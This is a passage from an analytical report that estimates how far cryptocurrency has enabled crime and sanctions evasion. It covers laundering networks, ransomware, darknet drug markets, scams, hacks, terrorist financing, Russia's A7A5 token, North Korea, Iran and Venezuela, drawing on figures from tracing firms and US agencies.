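In May 2025, FinCEN named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern", the first step towards cutting it off from American banks. Soon afterwards Telegram removed channels belonging to Haowang and Xinbi. Many vendors moved to Tudou, in which Huione had already bought a 30% stake, and Tudou's takings rose to about $70 million a week. Xinbi reappeared on Telegram, and its daily inflows grew by around 90%, according to TRM Labs.

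Huione Pay collapsed after FinCEN's final rule took effect on 17 November. By 2 December the company had stopped withdrawals after what looked like a bank run, though TRM is unsure whether the American measures caused the run. Customers with balances there lost access to their money, much as they would have at a failed bank.

A traditional hawala network doesn't have a single company whose failure could disrupt it this way. Huione offered launderers speed and a huge number of trading partners, but they depended on one payments company, one messaging service and stablecoins that an issuer can freeze. Their transactions also left a permanent record on the ledger. Still, the vendors' quick move to other platforms suggests that most of the business survived.

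### Replacement or tool?

Chris Urben, of the investigations firm Nardello & Co, told Chainalysis that the biggest recent change in Chinese laundering was "a rapid transition to crypto" from older informal systems. He mentioned the black market peso exchange, which swaps drug dollars for Latin American currency, and *fei qian* ("flying money"), a Chinese relative of hawala. He works on such cases, so his view deserves some weight. But Chainalysis sells crypto tracing tools, and such a transition would increase the need for them, so it had good reason to publish the remark.

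The American evidence suggests a narrower change. Reports to FinCEN on Chinese networks mostly concern bank accounts, cash deposits, property and goods, partly because banks filed most of them and can't see two foreign brokers settling in stablecoins. Even so, couriers still collect cash, money mules still deposit it in banks, and Chinese buyers still want dollars for houses and tuition fees. Stablecoins can replace the payment between brokers, but not these other parts.

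The timing points the same way. TRM's total for Chinese-language services in 2020 was only about $123 million, though according to the Treasury the networks had already been gaining ground for years by then. Their advantage over other launderers at that stage can hardly have come from cryptocurrency. (TRM may have missed a good deal in 2020, but it would have to have missed an enormous amount to change the conclusion.)

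Known cartel use of cryptocurrency is growing from a low base. TRM Labs estimates that launderers associated with the cartels had handled just over $3 billion in cryptocurrency by January 2026, most of it in the previous two years. That is perhaps $1.5 billion a year at most, while FinCEN counted $33 billion over five years, or nearly $7 billion a year, in reports that mention cash deposits. The two figures are hardly comparable, and both leave out a lot, but nothing in them suggests that stablecoins have displaced cash in the drug trade.

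How much a criminal gains from stablecoins depends on whether he starts with cash or cryptocurrency. If a network can already launder a cartel's cash for 2% through ordinary mirror transfers, stablecoins can't save the cartel more than $20,000 in fees on $1 million. Any larger gain would have to come from a lower risk of seizure, but the issuer's power to freeze tokens raises that risk. A hacker or scammer who already holds cryptocurrency gains much more from combining stablecoins with mirror transfers, because the brokers can turn his cryptocurrency into money he can spend. Without them, he would have to use an exchange, which might ask for his name.

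## Which crimes has cryptocurrency made possible or more profitable?

Stablecoins can make laundering cash slightly cheaper for a cartel, while the theft of cryptocurrency could not happen at all if cryptocurrency didn't exist. An average over all criminals would hide that difference, so we have to consider each crime separately and ask how the offender would otherwise have collected the money.

According to the U.S. Treasury, digital assets are the main channel for ransomware and certain investment scams. In drug trafficking, professional laundering and fraud in general, they are one method among many, alongside shell companies, smuggled cash and wire transfers. This is what criminals do now, and they might act differently without cryptocurrency.

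### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

Extortion by software is older than bitcoin. In 1989 thousands of people received a floppy disk in the post that supposedly contained information about AIDS. The program on it later made their files unusable and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Around 2012, gangs locked home computers behind a fake police notice and demanded a "fine" of perhaps $200, which victims paid by buying a prepaid voucher in a shop and typing in its code.

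Payment by mail, voucher or bank transfer limited the size of ransoms. Police can watch a post office box where victims send payments. Vouchers have a maximum value, and the issuer can cancel them. If a voucher holds at most $500, a victim has to buy a thousand to pay a $500,000 ransom, and the gang then has to turn a thousand codes into money. A bank transfer can carry $500,000, but the bank may block or reverse it.

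Ransoms of that size are now common. American financial institutions reported nearly $2.1 billion in ransomware payments across nearly 4,200 incidents from 2022 to 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury. The average was about $500,000 an incident, though a few very large payments probably pull it up. LockBit, a Russia-based gang, took more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims, or about $200,000 each.

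Criminals who commit financial sextortion can manage without cryptocurrency, unlike a gang demanding half a million dollars from a hospital. They obtain explicit images from someone, often a teenage boy, and threaten to release them. The victims have little money, so older payment methods still work. In one American case, extortionists who targeted thousands of people took about $1.7 million using Cash App and Apple Pay accounts alone, an average of at most about $850 per target. Other victims pay in gift cards, and some of these criminals do ask for cryptocurrency.

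Cryptocurrency also helps ransomware gangs divide ransoms. In LockBit and many other gangs, developers supply the software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share each ransom with the developers. The partners may live in different countries and not know one another's names, so splitting the ransom through bank accounts would expose all of them.

Even so, the gangs still move some of their money through companies. TRM Labs estimates that Akira, the highest-earning gang of 2025, took in $150 million that year, almost twice as much as the next gang. From August 2025, most of its takings ended up at a single large exchange.

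### More attacks, fewer payments

Ransomware income has stopped growing, at least for now. Chainalysis counted about $1.25 billion in payments in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, a fall of 35%. TRM Labs describes 2025 payments as steady and below their recent peak. Both companies tend to find more payments later, so the fall may turn out smaller.

But the number of attacks worldwide rose from 4,591 in 2023 to 5,289 in 2024, according to counts by American intelligence officials cited by the U.S. Treasury. Dividing Chainalysis's payment totals by these counts gives about $272,000 per attack in 2023 and $154,000 in 2024. These averages are rough because the two sources define attacks and payments in their own ways, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a drop of over 40%.

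The main reason seems to be that fewer victims pay. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs for victims, reported that about 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019, compared with 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Victims who hire a negotiator aren't typical, and Coveware has an interest in looking effective, but the decline is very large.

TRM Labs draws a similar conclusion from the websites where gangs name their victims. The number of names rose sharply in 2025 while payments stayed flat, which suggests that more victims were refusing to pay or recovering their files without paying. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that attacks increased. Gangs use these sites to put pressure on victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

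Cryptocurrency gave ransomware gangs a way to collect large ransoms, but it doesn't force victims to pay. Those with good backups don't need to buy their files back.

Without cryptocurrency, the gangs would probably still make some money, since people who can break into a company's network could sell the stolen data or empty the company's bank account, as the Dutch gang with the banking software did. But bank theft requires money mules to receive the money, and it works only on victims whose accounts the criminals can reach. Selling data has limits too, since a hospital's patient records are worth far more to the hospital than to any other buyer. Most of the roughly $1 billion a year therefore looks like a real gain from cryptocurrency. The damage to victims is larger than the ransoms. One group that attacked American cities and healthcare organisations caused tens of millions of dollars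 in losses and disrupted public services.

### Drugs by post

Foley and colleagues argued that cryptocurrency was transforming black markets by making "black e-commerce" possible. An online shop needs a way for strangers to pay at a distance, and drug sellers couldn't safely use cards or bank transfers because these record names. Bitcoin let them operate like legal online shops. On a typical darknet market, the buyer pays the site, which holds the money until the drugs arrive, and the buyer leaves a review.

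Online drug markets existed before bitcoin caught on, so comparing them with later markets that used it is a fairly good test of how much the payment method mattered. One of the early markets, the Farmer's Market, accepted PayPal, Western Union and cash. American prosecutors counted about 5,000 orders worth just over $1 million from January 2007 to October 2009. Silk Road opened in early 2011, took only bitcoin, and sold about $180 million worth of goods, nearly all of them drugs, before the FBI closed it in October 2013.

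Silk Road sold well over a hundred times as much per year. Bitcoin was not the only reason, since Silk Road also had reviews, a better-designed site and a lot of free publicity. But a site of that size would have had trouble keeping a PayPal account. There is a strong case that large, open online drug markets need cryptocurrency.

Darknet markets are still small compared with the drug trade as a whole. TRM Labs puts their receipts at $1.7 billion in 2025 and all online drug sales in cryptocurrency at $3.4 billion. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that Americans alone spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. The worldwide online sales equal about 2% of that.

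More than 90% of darknet sales go through Russian-language markets. Western markets that use coins with a public ledger took only about $60 million. That figure excludes the privacy coin Monero, and nearly half of the markets that opened in 2025 accept only Monero. Individual Western markets can be small. According to the U.S. Treasury, Nemesis had 1,000 sellers and sold nearly $30 million worth of drugs from 2021 to 2024, an average of about $30,000 per seller over the market's life.

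It's also unclear whether online drug sales are growing. TRM says they are, and darknet markets took in 20% more in 2025 than in 2024. But TRM's figure for other sellers of banned substances fell from $3 billion to $1.6 billion, and the combined total for the two groups fell by roughly a quarter, from about $4.4 billion to $3.3 billion. TRM suggests that some independent sellers moved to the markets and that others became harder to see.

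### Do online sales add to street sales?

Dealers gain much less when online sales only replace street sales, as seems to have mostly happened in Russia. TRM Labs says that darknet markets there and in other post-Soviet countries have overwhelmingly replaced street dealing. Sellers hide the drugs in public places and send the buyer the location after payment. This is quick, and buyer and seller never meet, but sellers still need couriers, some of whom steal packages. Passers-by also look for the packages, and some sellers employ enforcers, known as "athletes", to deal with both.

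Western evidence is older and mixed. Judith Aldridge and David Décary-Hétu found in *Not an "Ebay for Drugs"* (2014) that 31–45% of Silk Road's revenue came from sales large enough to suggest that the buyers were themselves dealers. Those drugs were presumably resold in person, so the website supplied street dealers as well as competing with them. Monica Barratt and colleagues (2016) interviewed a small group of Silk Road customers, some of whom said that easy access had led them to take more drugs, at least for a time. Such interviews can show that online markets create some new demand, but not how much.

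Cryptocurrency may matter more in the trade in drug ingredients than the sums suggest. TRM counted only $39.1 million in cryptocurrency payments to Chinese makers of drug ingredients in 2025, but ingredients cost little compared with the finished drug, so a small payment can support a large business. But traffickers have other ways to pay for them. In June 2025 FinCEN acted against three Mexican financial institutions that it accused of, among other things, facilitating payments for fentanyl ingredients.

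Cryptocurrency helps the ordinary drug trade mainly by moving money faster. The Drug Enforcement Administration reports that professional launderers will release cryptocurrency to a cartel as soon as they receive its cash. This helps the cartel pay its suppliers sooner, but it doesn't increase drug sales.

### Investment scams

In a typical cryptocurrency investment scam, a stranger befriends the victim online, spends weeks or months gaining trust, and then recommends a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, so the victim deposits more money. When the victim tries to withdraw it, the scammers demand "taxes" or fees.

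Investment scams probably matter more to the overall answer than ransomware and theft combined. TRM Labs attributes 62% of the $35 billion sent to fraud schemes worldwide in 2025 to investment scams, or about $22 billion.

The FBI's complaint figures cover only victims in the United States who come forward, but they allow comparisons with other payment methods. FOX 29's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* puts reported losses to internet crime in 2025 at $20.877 billion, of which $11.366 billion was related to cryptocurrency. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 18% of all complaints but 54% of the losses. Their average loss was about $63,000, compared with about $11,500 for all other complaints.

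Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the total losses reported to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that cryptocurrency featured in 72% of these cases and $7.2 billion of the losses. That is about 84% of the money lost. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints separately, puts investment scam losses at $7.9 billion, according to AARP. Adding the FBI and FTC figures would count some losses twice, because some victims complain to both agencies.

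These numbers may overstate how much the scams depend on cryptocurrency, because "related to cryptocurrency" doesn't always mean that the victim paid in it. Scammers also use it to lure victims. The U.S. Treasury describes a case in which launderers handled over $73 million from such scams. Victims wired money to American bank accounts that belonged to shell companies, and the launderers' associates then converted it into stablecoins to move it abroad. Nobody seems to have published how much of the $7.2 billion victims first paid through banks.

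### What banks can carry

Business email compromise is the best comparison. A criminal breaks into or imitates a company's email and persuades someone to send a payment, often for a genuine invoice, to the wrong bank account. Companies reported $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, according to IC3. Wire transfers are central to the crime, according to The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*. An accounts clerk who expects to pay a supplier by bank transfer would be suspicious of a request for bitcoin.

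So a multi-billion-dollar fraud can run through banks, even though they can refuse or recall payments. The largest American healthcare fraud case by loss also targeted government money paid in ordinary dollars. Prosecutors charged 11 people over $10.6 billion in false claims to Medicare.

A single fraudulent invoice is easier to get past a bank than a long series of payments. The victim of an investment scam may make ten payments over several months, and the bank can question each one. If the victim pays in cryptocurrency, the bank sees a customer sending money to his own account at an exchange, which millions of people do lawfully. The bank can't see the transfer from the exchange to the scammer, and the network can't reverse it.

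We can roughly estimate the difference with the earlier formula, using the mule's 20% fee and invented figures for the other rates. Suppose that a scammer takes $100,000 through a money mule, and that banks stop or recall a quarter of these payments on average. He keeps $60,000. If he uses cryptocurrency instead, pays 10% in fees and loses 10% of the rest to freezing, he keeps $81,000. His advantage is $21,000, about a quarter of what he keeps with cryptocurrency. If banks would have stopped half of the payments, his advantage rises to $41,000.

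Scammers can also switch to investments other than cryptocurrency. The U.S. Treasury describes schemes in which fraudsters pose as financial advisers on social media, promote a little-known Chinese company's shares on an American exchange, and sell their own holdings once the price has risen. Victims buy real shares with ordinary money, so the fraudsters need neither cryptocurrency nor money mules to collect it. Complaints about such schemes rose by 300% in the first half of 2025, and the overall figures for investment fraud fit that pattern.

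| Investment fraud reported to the FBI | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving cryptocurrency | $5.8 billion | $7.2 billion | +24% |
| Everything else | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | About +80% |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $8.6 billion | +31% |

Fraud without cryptocurrency grew faster, although from a much lower base. One year is too short to establish a trend, and rounding affects the smaller figures, but the difference suggests that some cryptocurrency fraud would continue in another form if cryptocurrency disappeared.

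Scams have also changed in ways unrelated to payment. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia staff their scam centres partly with people they have lured with fake job offers and hold by force. They have also begun using artificial intelligence to write messages and imitate voices. AARP reports that the FBI linked $893 million in reported losses in 2025 to AI. Cheap labour and more convincing deception would have increased fraud under any payment system, so it's quite hard to say how much of the growth is due to cryptocurrency.

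Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, took in about $6.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to TRM Labs. They don't depend on cryptocurrency, since Bernard Madoff ran a larger one for decades with bank transfers and cheques, but cryptocurrency helps them reach more people. One scheme, Treasure NFT, took roughly $800 million and spread widely in India and Pakistan.

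Cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that accept banknotes and send cryptocurrency to an address, let a scammer abroad take cash from someone who has never opened an account at an exchange. Reported losses rose from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). There were just over 13,000 complaints in 2025, with an average loss of nearly $30,000. Sending that much by gift card, the obvious alternative, would take 60 cards of $500. Kiosks make it easier for scammers to collect large sums remotely, as bitcoin did for ransomware gangs, though they account for only about 3% of cryptocurrency losses.

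Because cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, victims also become targets for a second fraud, in which fake lawyers and officials offer to get the money back for a fee. ASIS International reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such offers in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That averages over $130,000 per complaint, so the figure may include money that victims had already lost in the first scam.

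### Theft from exchanges and protocols

TRM Labs counted $2.87 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. The average loss per hack was $19.5 million, but the median was only $1.3 million. Ten thefts accounted for 81% of the money, and one of them, from the exchange Bybit, accounted for just over half the total.

Only part of this crime has no earlier equivalent. A protocol, here, is a program on a blockchain that holds customers' money and moves it by fixed rules. If the rules contain a mistake, an attacker can sometimes make the program send them the money without breaking into anything. TRM puts losses from attacks that exploit faulty code, and from similar attacks on protocols, at $627 million in 2025, or 22% of the total.

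Most of the rest, $2.2 billion, came from attacks on the companies and people who hold the keys. These look more like bank robbery by computer, which existed before cryptocurrency. In 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of the orders, and about $20 million of the $101 million that went through was soon returned. The thieves got away with $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had tried to take.

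Thieves who steal the keys to $1 billion in bitcoin have an advantage over those who hack a bank, because no bank can refuse their orders. Cryptocurrency thieves still have to sell what they take, often at a discount, and issuers can freeze some stablecoins, so they can spend less than the $2.87 billion they stole. But hacking banks, the best alternative, has produced far smaller sums.

### Terrorist financing

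The Treasury's *National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2024) judged that terrorist groups still preferred traditional financial products and services. FATF's 2025 update on terrorist financing found that these groups still widely used cash and hawala, an informal system for transferring money.

Armed groups have practical reasons to use cash rather than cryptocurrency. A group that controls territory can tax shops and lorries in cash, and it pays its fighters in cash because few shops where they live take anything else. Attacks can be cheap, so a group may never need to move a large sum at once. Hawala brokers already transfer money in places such as Somalia and Afghanistan, where banks are scarce.

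The best-documented terrorist groups are known to have handled only small sums in cryptocurrency. TRM Labs has identified dozens of addresses that belong to Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Payments through them ranged from $100 to $15,000 and totaled hundreds of thousands of dollars. The branch has used cryptocurrency to collect donations, pay other branches and fund attacks. Even a few thousand dollars can matter a great deal for these purposes, so the total is a poor measure of the danger.

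Some reported figures are much larger. In 2025, Israel issued seizure orders for wallets that it linked to Hamas and that had handled over $350 million in total. Eight addresses that the United States linked to the Houthis in Yemen had handled over $1.8 billion. These figures measure volume rather than income, and volume can include the same money many times. A wallet may also belong to a money-changing business with many other customers. The Houthis run a de facto government with ports and a large army, so their payments for drones and other military goods resemble a sanctioned state's purchases more than a terrorist cell's.

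Perhaps the most telling evidence is that Hamas's armed wing, which had publicly asked supporters for bitcoin, told them to stop in April 2023, saying it was concerned for their safety. The public ledger had made donors easier to find. Cash donations leave no such record, but supporters have to be close enough to hand them over.

Cryptocurrency helps terrorist groups collect money from distant donors, who could otherwise send it only through banks, money-transfer companies or travellers carrying cash. According to TRM, most of the past year's convictions worldwide for financing terrorism with cryptocurrency involved fundraising campaigns for Islamic State members and their families in Syrian camps. That may partly reflect how easily investigators can trace donations on a public ledger. Hawala payments leave less evidence, so comparing convictions would exaggerate cryptocurrency's role.

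### The crimes compared

The table rates each crime's dependence on cryptocurrency by how much of that crime would probably disappear if offenders had to use the best alternative. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Crime | Dependence on cryptocurrency | Scale | Best alternative | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from exchanges and protocols | Total for this form of theft | $2.87 billion worldwide in 2025 (TRM Labs) | Hacking banks, which can stop or recall payments | Strong on the sums; fair on the alternative |
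| Ransomware against organisations | Very high | About $0.7 billion a year in American reports, 2022–2024 (U.S. Treasury) | Bank theft, selling stolen data, small ransoms by voucher | Strong: earlier ransoms were far smaller |
| Darknet drug markets | High for the markets, low for the drug trade | $1.7 billion worldwide in 2025 (TRM Labs) | Street dealing | Fair on sales; weak on whether they are extra |
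| Cryptocurrency investment scams | Fairly high | $7.2 billion in American complaints in 2025 (ASIS International) | Money mules' bank accounts, share scams | Strong on current use; weak on what would replace it |
| Financial sextortion | Low | No reliable total | Payment apps, gift cards | Fair: cases show it working without cryptocurrency |
| Terrorist financing | Low for most groups | Hundreds of thousands of dollars for the best-documented branch (TRM Labs) | Cash, hawala, banks | Weak: most of the money is hidden |
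| Wholesale drug trafficking | Low | Just over $3 billion laundered for cartels up to January 2026 (TRM Labs) | Cash, mirror transfers | Fair |
| Business email compromise | Very low | $3 billion in American complaints in 2025 (IC3) | Bank transfers, already the main method | Strong |

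## Has cryptocurrency helped sanctioned states?

Most of the offenders in that table could fall back on cash or somebody else's bank account. A heavily sanctioned government doesn't need to hide its money from its own police, but many foreign banks refuse to handle it, and banknotes are impractical for large purchases such as a shipload of machine tools. If cryptocurrency offers anyone a large advantage over the ordinary financial system, it should offer one to these states.

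### How a country gets cut off

Suppose a Russian company owes a Turkish supplier $1 million. The two companies' banks both keep dollar accounts at the same bank in New York, known as their correspondent. The Russian bank sends an instruction over SWIFT, a messaging network that most international banks use. The New York bank moves $1 million from one account to the other, and the Turkish bank pays the supplier. Most dollar payments between foreigners pass through an American bank in roughly this way, so the American government can stop them even if it has no power over the two companies.

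One way to do this is to bar American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for a foreign bank. FinCEN has proposed this for MBaer, a Swiss bank, over alleged money laundering for corrupt Venezuelans and illicit Russian and Iranian business. Banks in third countries fear the same treatment, so many refuse sanctioned customers even when they want to pay in currencies other than the dollar. Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that finances the defence industry, is under sanctions from the United States, Britain, the European Union and others, and has also lost access to SWIFT, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *A7 Abroad* (2025). Losing SWIFT matters less than losing the accounts, because a bank can send payment instructions another way.

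CVJ.CH's *A7A5* describes how companies in Russia can use a token to pay abroad when they lack a bank account for the payment. A company pays rubles into Promsvyazbank, receives ruble tokens and sends them abroad. The recipient swaps them for USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, and then swaps the USDT for local money. No sanctioned bank appears in the cross-border part of the payment.

But the token doesn't create dollars. When the supplier's agent swaps ruble tokens for USDT, somebody else has to take the tokens, presumably because they want rubles to buy Russian goods. If few people want rubles, the token's price falls or the swap doesn't happen. The token also can't make a frightened supplier accept the order, and Tether can still freeze the USDT received in the swap.

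### Garantex, Grinex and A7

Garantex was a Russian exchange that served ransomware gangs and darknet markets as well as people evading sanctions. The United States sanctioned it in 2022, but it stayed open for almost three more years. In March 2025 the US Secret Service and its partners seized the exchange's main website and over $26 million in cryptocurrency, according to Arete's *US sanctions Grinex crypto exchange illicit use*. Tether froze USDT in Garantex's wallets at about the same time, and the frozen and seized funds may be largely the same money.

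Telegram channels linked to Garantex quickly began promoting a successor, Grinex. TRM Labs found that assets had moved from Garantex to Grinex through the ruble token A7A5. Its report *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* also describes a surge in trading at a smaller exchange, Meer, in the months after the raid.

A7A5 belongs to a larger business called A7, which Promsvyazbank set up in late 2024 with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch convicted over the theft of $1 billion from his country's banks. The Russian state openly supports A7. President Putin attended a virtual ribbon-cutting for its Vladivostok branch, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *A7 Investigation Letter* (2026). Old Vector, a company in Kyrgyzstan, issues the A7A5 token, which is supposed to be backed by rubles at Promsvyazbank.

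A state that controls a stablecoin's issuer avoids the risk that the issuer will freeze its tokens. *National Security Advisory*, a document from the staff of US Senator Warren, a prominent critic of the industry, reports that A7A5's operators destroyed $400 million of tokens after sanctions on the wallets holding them, and immediately issued the same amount to new wallets. Tether, which issues USDT, would be more likely to freeze such tokens than to replace them. However, TRM found that USDT was still the main currency for A7's cross-border payments, so the protection covers only the Russian side of those payments.

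### Ninety-three billion, twice

TRM's figures for A7 can't be added together. It gives $72 billion for A7A5 and "an additional" $39 billion for the A7 network's wallets, but the sum of $111 billion exceeds its $93 billion total for all sanctioned entities and jurisdictions in 2025.

| 2025 figures | TRM Labs | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| A7A5 token | $72 billion | $93.3 billion |
| All sanctioned entities | $93 billion | $104 billion |
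| Difference | $21 billion | $10.7 billion |

The difference of $21 billion has to cover every sanctioned party's other receipts, including those of Garantex, Iran and the Prince Group. So at least $18 billion of the $39 billion must either be A7A5 that TRM had already counted or fall outside the sanctions total. Elsewhere in the report, TRM puts A7's volume at $56 billion. TRM doesn't explain the larger figure, which may include outgoing payments or cover a longer period.

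Blockhead's *Sanctions Evasion Through Crypto Surged Sevenfold in 2025, Chainalysis Report Shows* gives Chainalysis's figures, including $93.3 billion for A7A5 alone. That figure is easy to confuse with TRM's $93 billion for all sanctioned parties, but the near match is a coincidence. PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* makes a worse mistake by describing TRM's $158 billion for every kind of crime as the volume related to sanctions.

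The two vendors' figures for the token differ by $21.3 billion. Every transfer is public, so neither vendor could have missed that much, and they must have used different rules about which transfers to count. For example, one may have excluded more of the token's artificial trading, which TRM estimates at about 34% of the total.

### Is it crime or trade?

If a shop in Kazan buys $50,000 worth of Chinese refrigerators and pays through A7, the purchase may be legal in both countries. Russia passed a law in 2024 allowing cryptocurrency in foreign payments, according to Garcia (2026), in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*. The vendors still count the payment as illicit because the United States has sanctioned A7. The same network also pays for weapons parts. TRM found that Garantex sent $1.31 million to a Chinese freight company that had agreed to ship missile navigation components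 to Russia. The ledger shows the amount and the addresses, but not what the payment was for.

A7A5's trading peaked in July 2025, a month before the United States sanctioned A7 and the token's issuer. Much of the volume now counted as illicit therefore moved before those sanctions, though Promsvyazbank and Shor were already sanctioned.

A7 claims to have processed $91.5 billion by January 2026, about 13% of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *U.S. Treasury cracks down on Russian shadow banking network funding Iran*. These figures imply total trade of about $700 billion, which we can compare with the other figures.

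| Measure | Annual sum | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A7A5 volume, Chainalysis | $93.3 billion | 13% |
| A7A5 volume, TRM | $72 billion | 10% |
| TRM's figure less 34% for artificial trading | $47.5 billion | 7% |
| Payments through A7's "sub-agents", U.S. Treasury | About $11.3 billion | 1.6% |

The last row comes from the Treasury's finding that A7's sub-agents, foreign shell companies that make payments for it, processed more than $17 billion from January 2025 to June 2026. That is a minimum, because the Treasury can count only what it has found. A7's own claim is more likely to be too high, since a payments company has an incentive to overstate its volume. The similarity between A7's claim and Chainalysis's figure for the A7A5 token doesn't confirm either one, because A7 also makes payments without the token and the same token can change hands many times.

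Grinex was the main exchange for swapping A7A5 for USDT, and percentages from Global Ledger, another tracing vendor, imply that it handled about $16.5 billion in total. Other exchanges also handled some swaps, but the amount of A7A5 converted to dollars abroad was probably well below the $72 billion or $93 billion that moved on the ledger. Even by A7's own figure, 87% of Russia's foreign trade went through other channels.

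### A7 still needed banks

The Treasury's case against A7 is mostly about banks. *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that FinCEN found the sub-agents held accounts at about 435 financial institutions in 83 countries. They falsified trade documents and descriptions of goods to make the payments look like ordinary business. *The US imposes sanctions on Russian financial network A7* (Zaikova) cites a Financial Times investigation that traced more than $6.9 billion moved through at least 200 shell companies and international banks such as Citigroup and Standard Chartered.

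This is trade-based laundering, an older method, on a very large scale. The best-known case of a state evading sanctions with cryptocurrency therefore also relied on bank accounts. It's hard to tell how much the token added. It may have let A7 move value between its own companies faster and with less scrutiny, and TRM describes it as an internal means of settlement. But suppliers at the end of the chain often want payment into a bank account.

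### North Korea

North Korea has gained more clearly than Russia, because it steals cryptocurrency instead of paying with it. TRM Labs attributes $1.92 billion of thefts in 2025 to North Korean hackers, two thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide, and Chainalysis puts their total at over $2 billion. The income is very uneven. Chainalysis counted about $660 million in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024, and a single theft from the exchange Bybit made up about three quarters of TRM's figure for 2025. According to Warren, investigators also suspect North Korea of stealing $285 million in one attack in spring 2026.

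Estimates of how much these thefts matter to the state are weak, because nobody outside the government knows its revenue. In March 2024 a United Nations panel of experts passed on one unnamed country's estimate that cybercrime brought in about half of North Korea's foreign currency, but the panel didn't publish the calculation behind it. If the $660 million from 2023 was that half, other sources brought in a similar sum. Had those sources stayed the same, the thefts of 2025 would have made up about three quarters of the total. But North Korea has since sold a lot of ammunition to Russia, so the true share could be much lower.

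The sums are still large for North Korea. The 2025 thefts were worth several times its officially recorded exports, which are well under half a billion dollars a year.

They are not all income, however. North Korea can't pay for fuel or machinery with coins that every large exchange is looking for, so its hackers increasingly depend on Chinese over-the-counter brokers for usable money. If these brokers demand the 10–20% discount that some sellers of openly criminal coins accept, $1.92 billion would bring in between $1.54 billion and $1.73 billion, or less if any coins were frozen. The discount may well be higher, since few buyers want to be caught with North Korea's money. The brokers could also cheat North Korea, which couldn't take them to court.

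North Korea's best alternative to cryptocurrency was bank theft. American prosecutors blame North Korean hackers for the attack on Bangladesh's central bank, which brought in $81 million. The hackers would need about 20 such thefts a year to match the 2025 cryptocurrency total after a 15% discount. Most of the cryptocurrency income therefore looks like a real advantage, and it's the strongest example among the sanctioned states.

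### Iran

Most cryptocurrency in Iran belongs to people who aren't working for the state. TRM Labs counted about $10 billion of incoming and outgoing activity there in 2025 and classed $580 million of it, or 5.9%, as illicit. Ordinary Iranians have good reasons to hold dollars in some form when their currency is losing value. During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, volume rose about 35% while the number of transactions fell 40%, which suggests fewer but richer people were moving their savings.

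Chainalysis gives a much larger figure for the state. It estimates that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, and its allied militias moved $3 billion in 2025. In January, its estimate was more than $2 billion. These figures are only loosely comparable with TRM's $580 million because Chainalysis includes allies outside Iran, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis.

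TRM's figure of roughly $600 million for all illicit Iranian activity in 2024 also seems too low. In a case study of two exchanges registered in Britain, which TRM considers a single business, it found about $620 million in IRGC-linked transactions that year. The country total presumably leaves out much of what Iranians do through companies abroad. Reuters estimated that another network, Shelbit, had handled more than $4 billion since May 2024, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the Shelbit and Aban Tether crypto sanctions tell us*. Shelbit denied knowingly helping anyone evade sanctions, and the United States sanctioned it in 2026.

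Iran's oil exports are worth far more than these cryptocurrency flows. The US Energy Information Administration estimated Iran's oil export revenue at $53 billion in 2023. TRM's illicit total would be about 1% of that and Chainalysis's about 6%, and only part of either can be payment for oil. Chinese refineries buy most of the oil, and the money moves mainly through what American officials call shadow banking, in which Iranian exchange houses control shell companies in places like Hong Kong and Dubai. The US Treasury said in a 2026 sanctions announcement that one Singapore company had helped pay for tens of millions of dollars' worth of Iranian trade since late 2025. FinCEN has identified about $9 billion in suspected Iranian shadow banking that passed through American correspondent accounts in 2024, fifteen times what TRM classed as illicit Iranian cryptocurrency that year.

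So Iran was still getting money through the system that was supposed to exclude it. According to the Treasury, Iranian users, including the central bank, also used A7's sub-agents. The Asia Times article based on Chainalysis's work stresses how quickly states are adopting cryptocurrency, but it still calls shell companies and hidden bank accounts "the bedrock of illicit finance".

Cryptocurrency also failed Iranians when they lost the internet. During protests in late December 2025 and early January 2026, the government shut down most connections, and cryptocurrency volume fell by roughly 60% compared with a year earlier. Hundreds of millions of dollars still moved, probably because a few well-connected users could get online. Iran has since proposed charging ships fees in cryptocurrency for passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Such a fee would suit cryptocurrency rather well, since a shipowner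 who can't legally send a bank transfer to Iran could still send a stablecoin. (It would still be illegal for many of them.)

### Venezuela

Venezuela first tried its own token, the petro, which the government launched in 2018 and said was backed by oil. Hardly anyone outside the country would accept it, and the government abandoned it in 2024. Dollar stablecoins worked better because people already wanted them. According to TRM Labs, Venezuelans use the stablecoin USDT to shop, receive money from relatives abroad and protect themselves against the falling bolívar.

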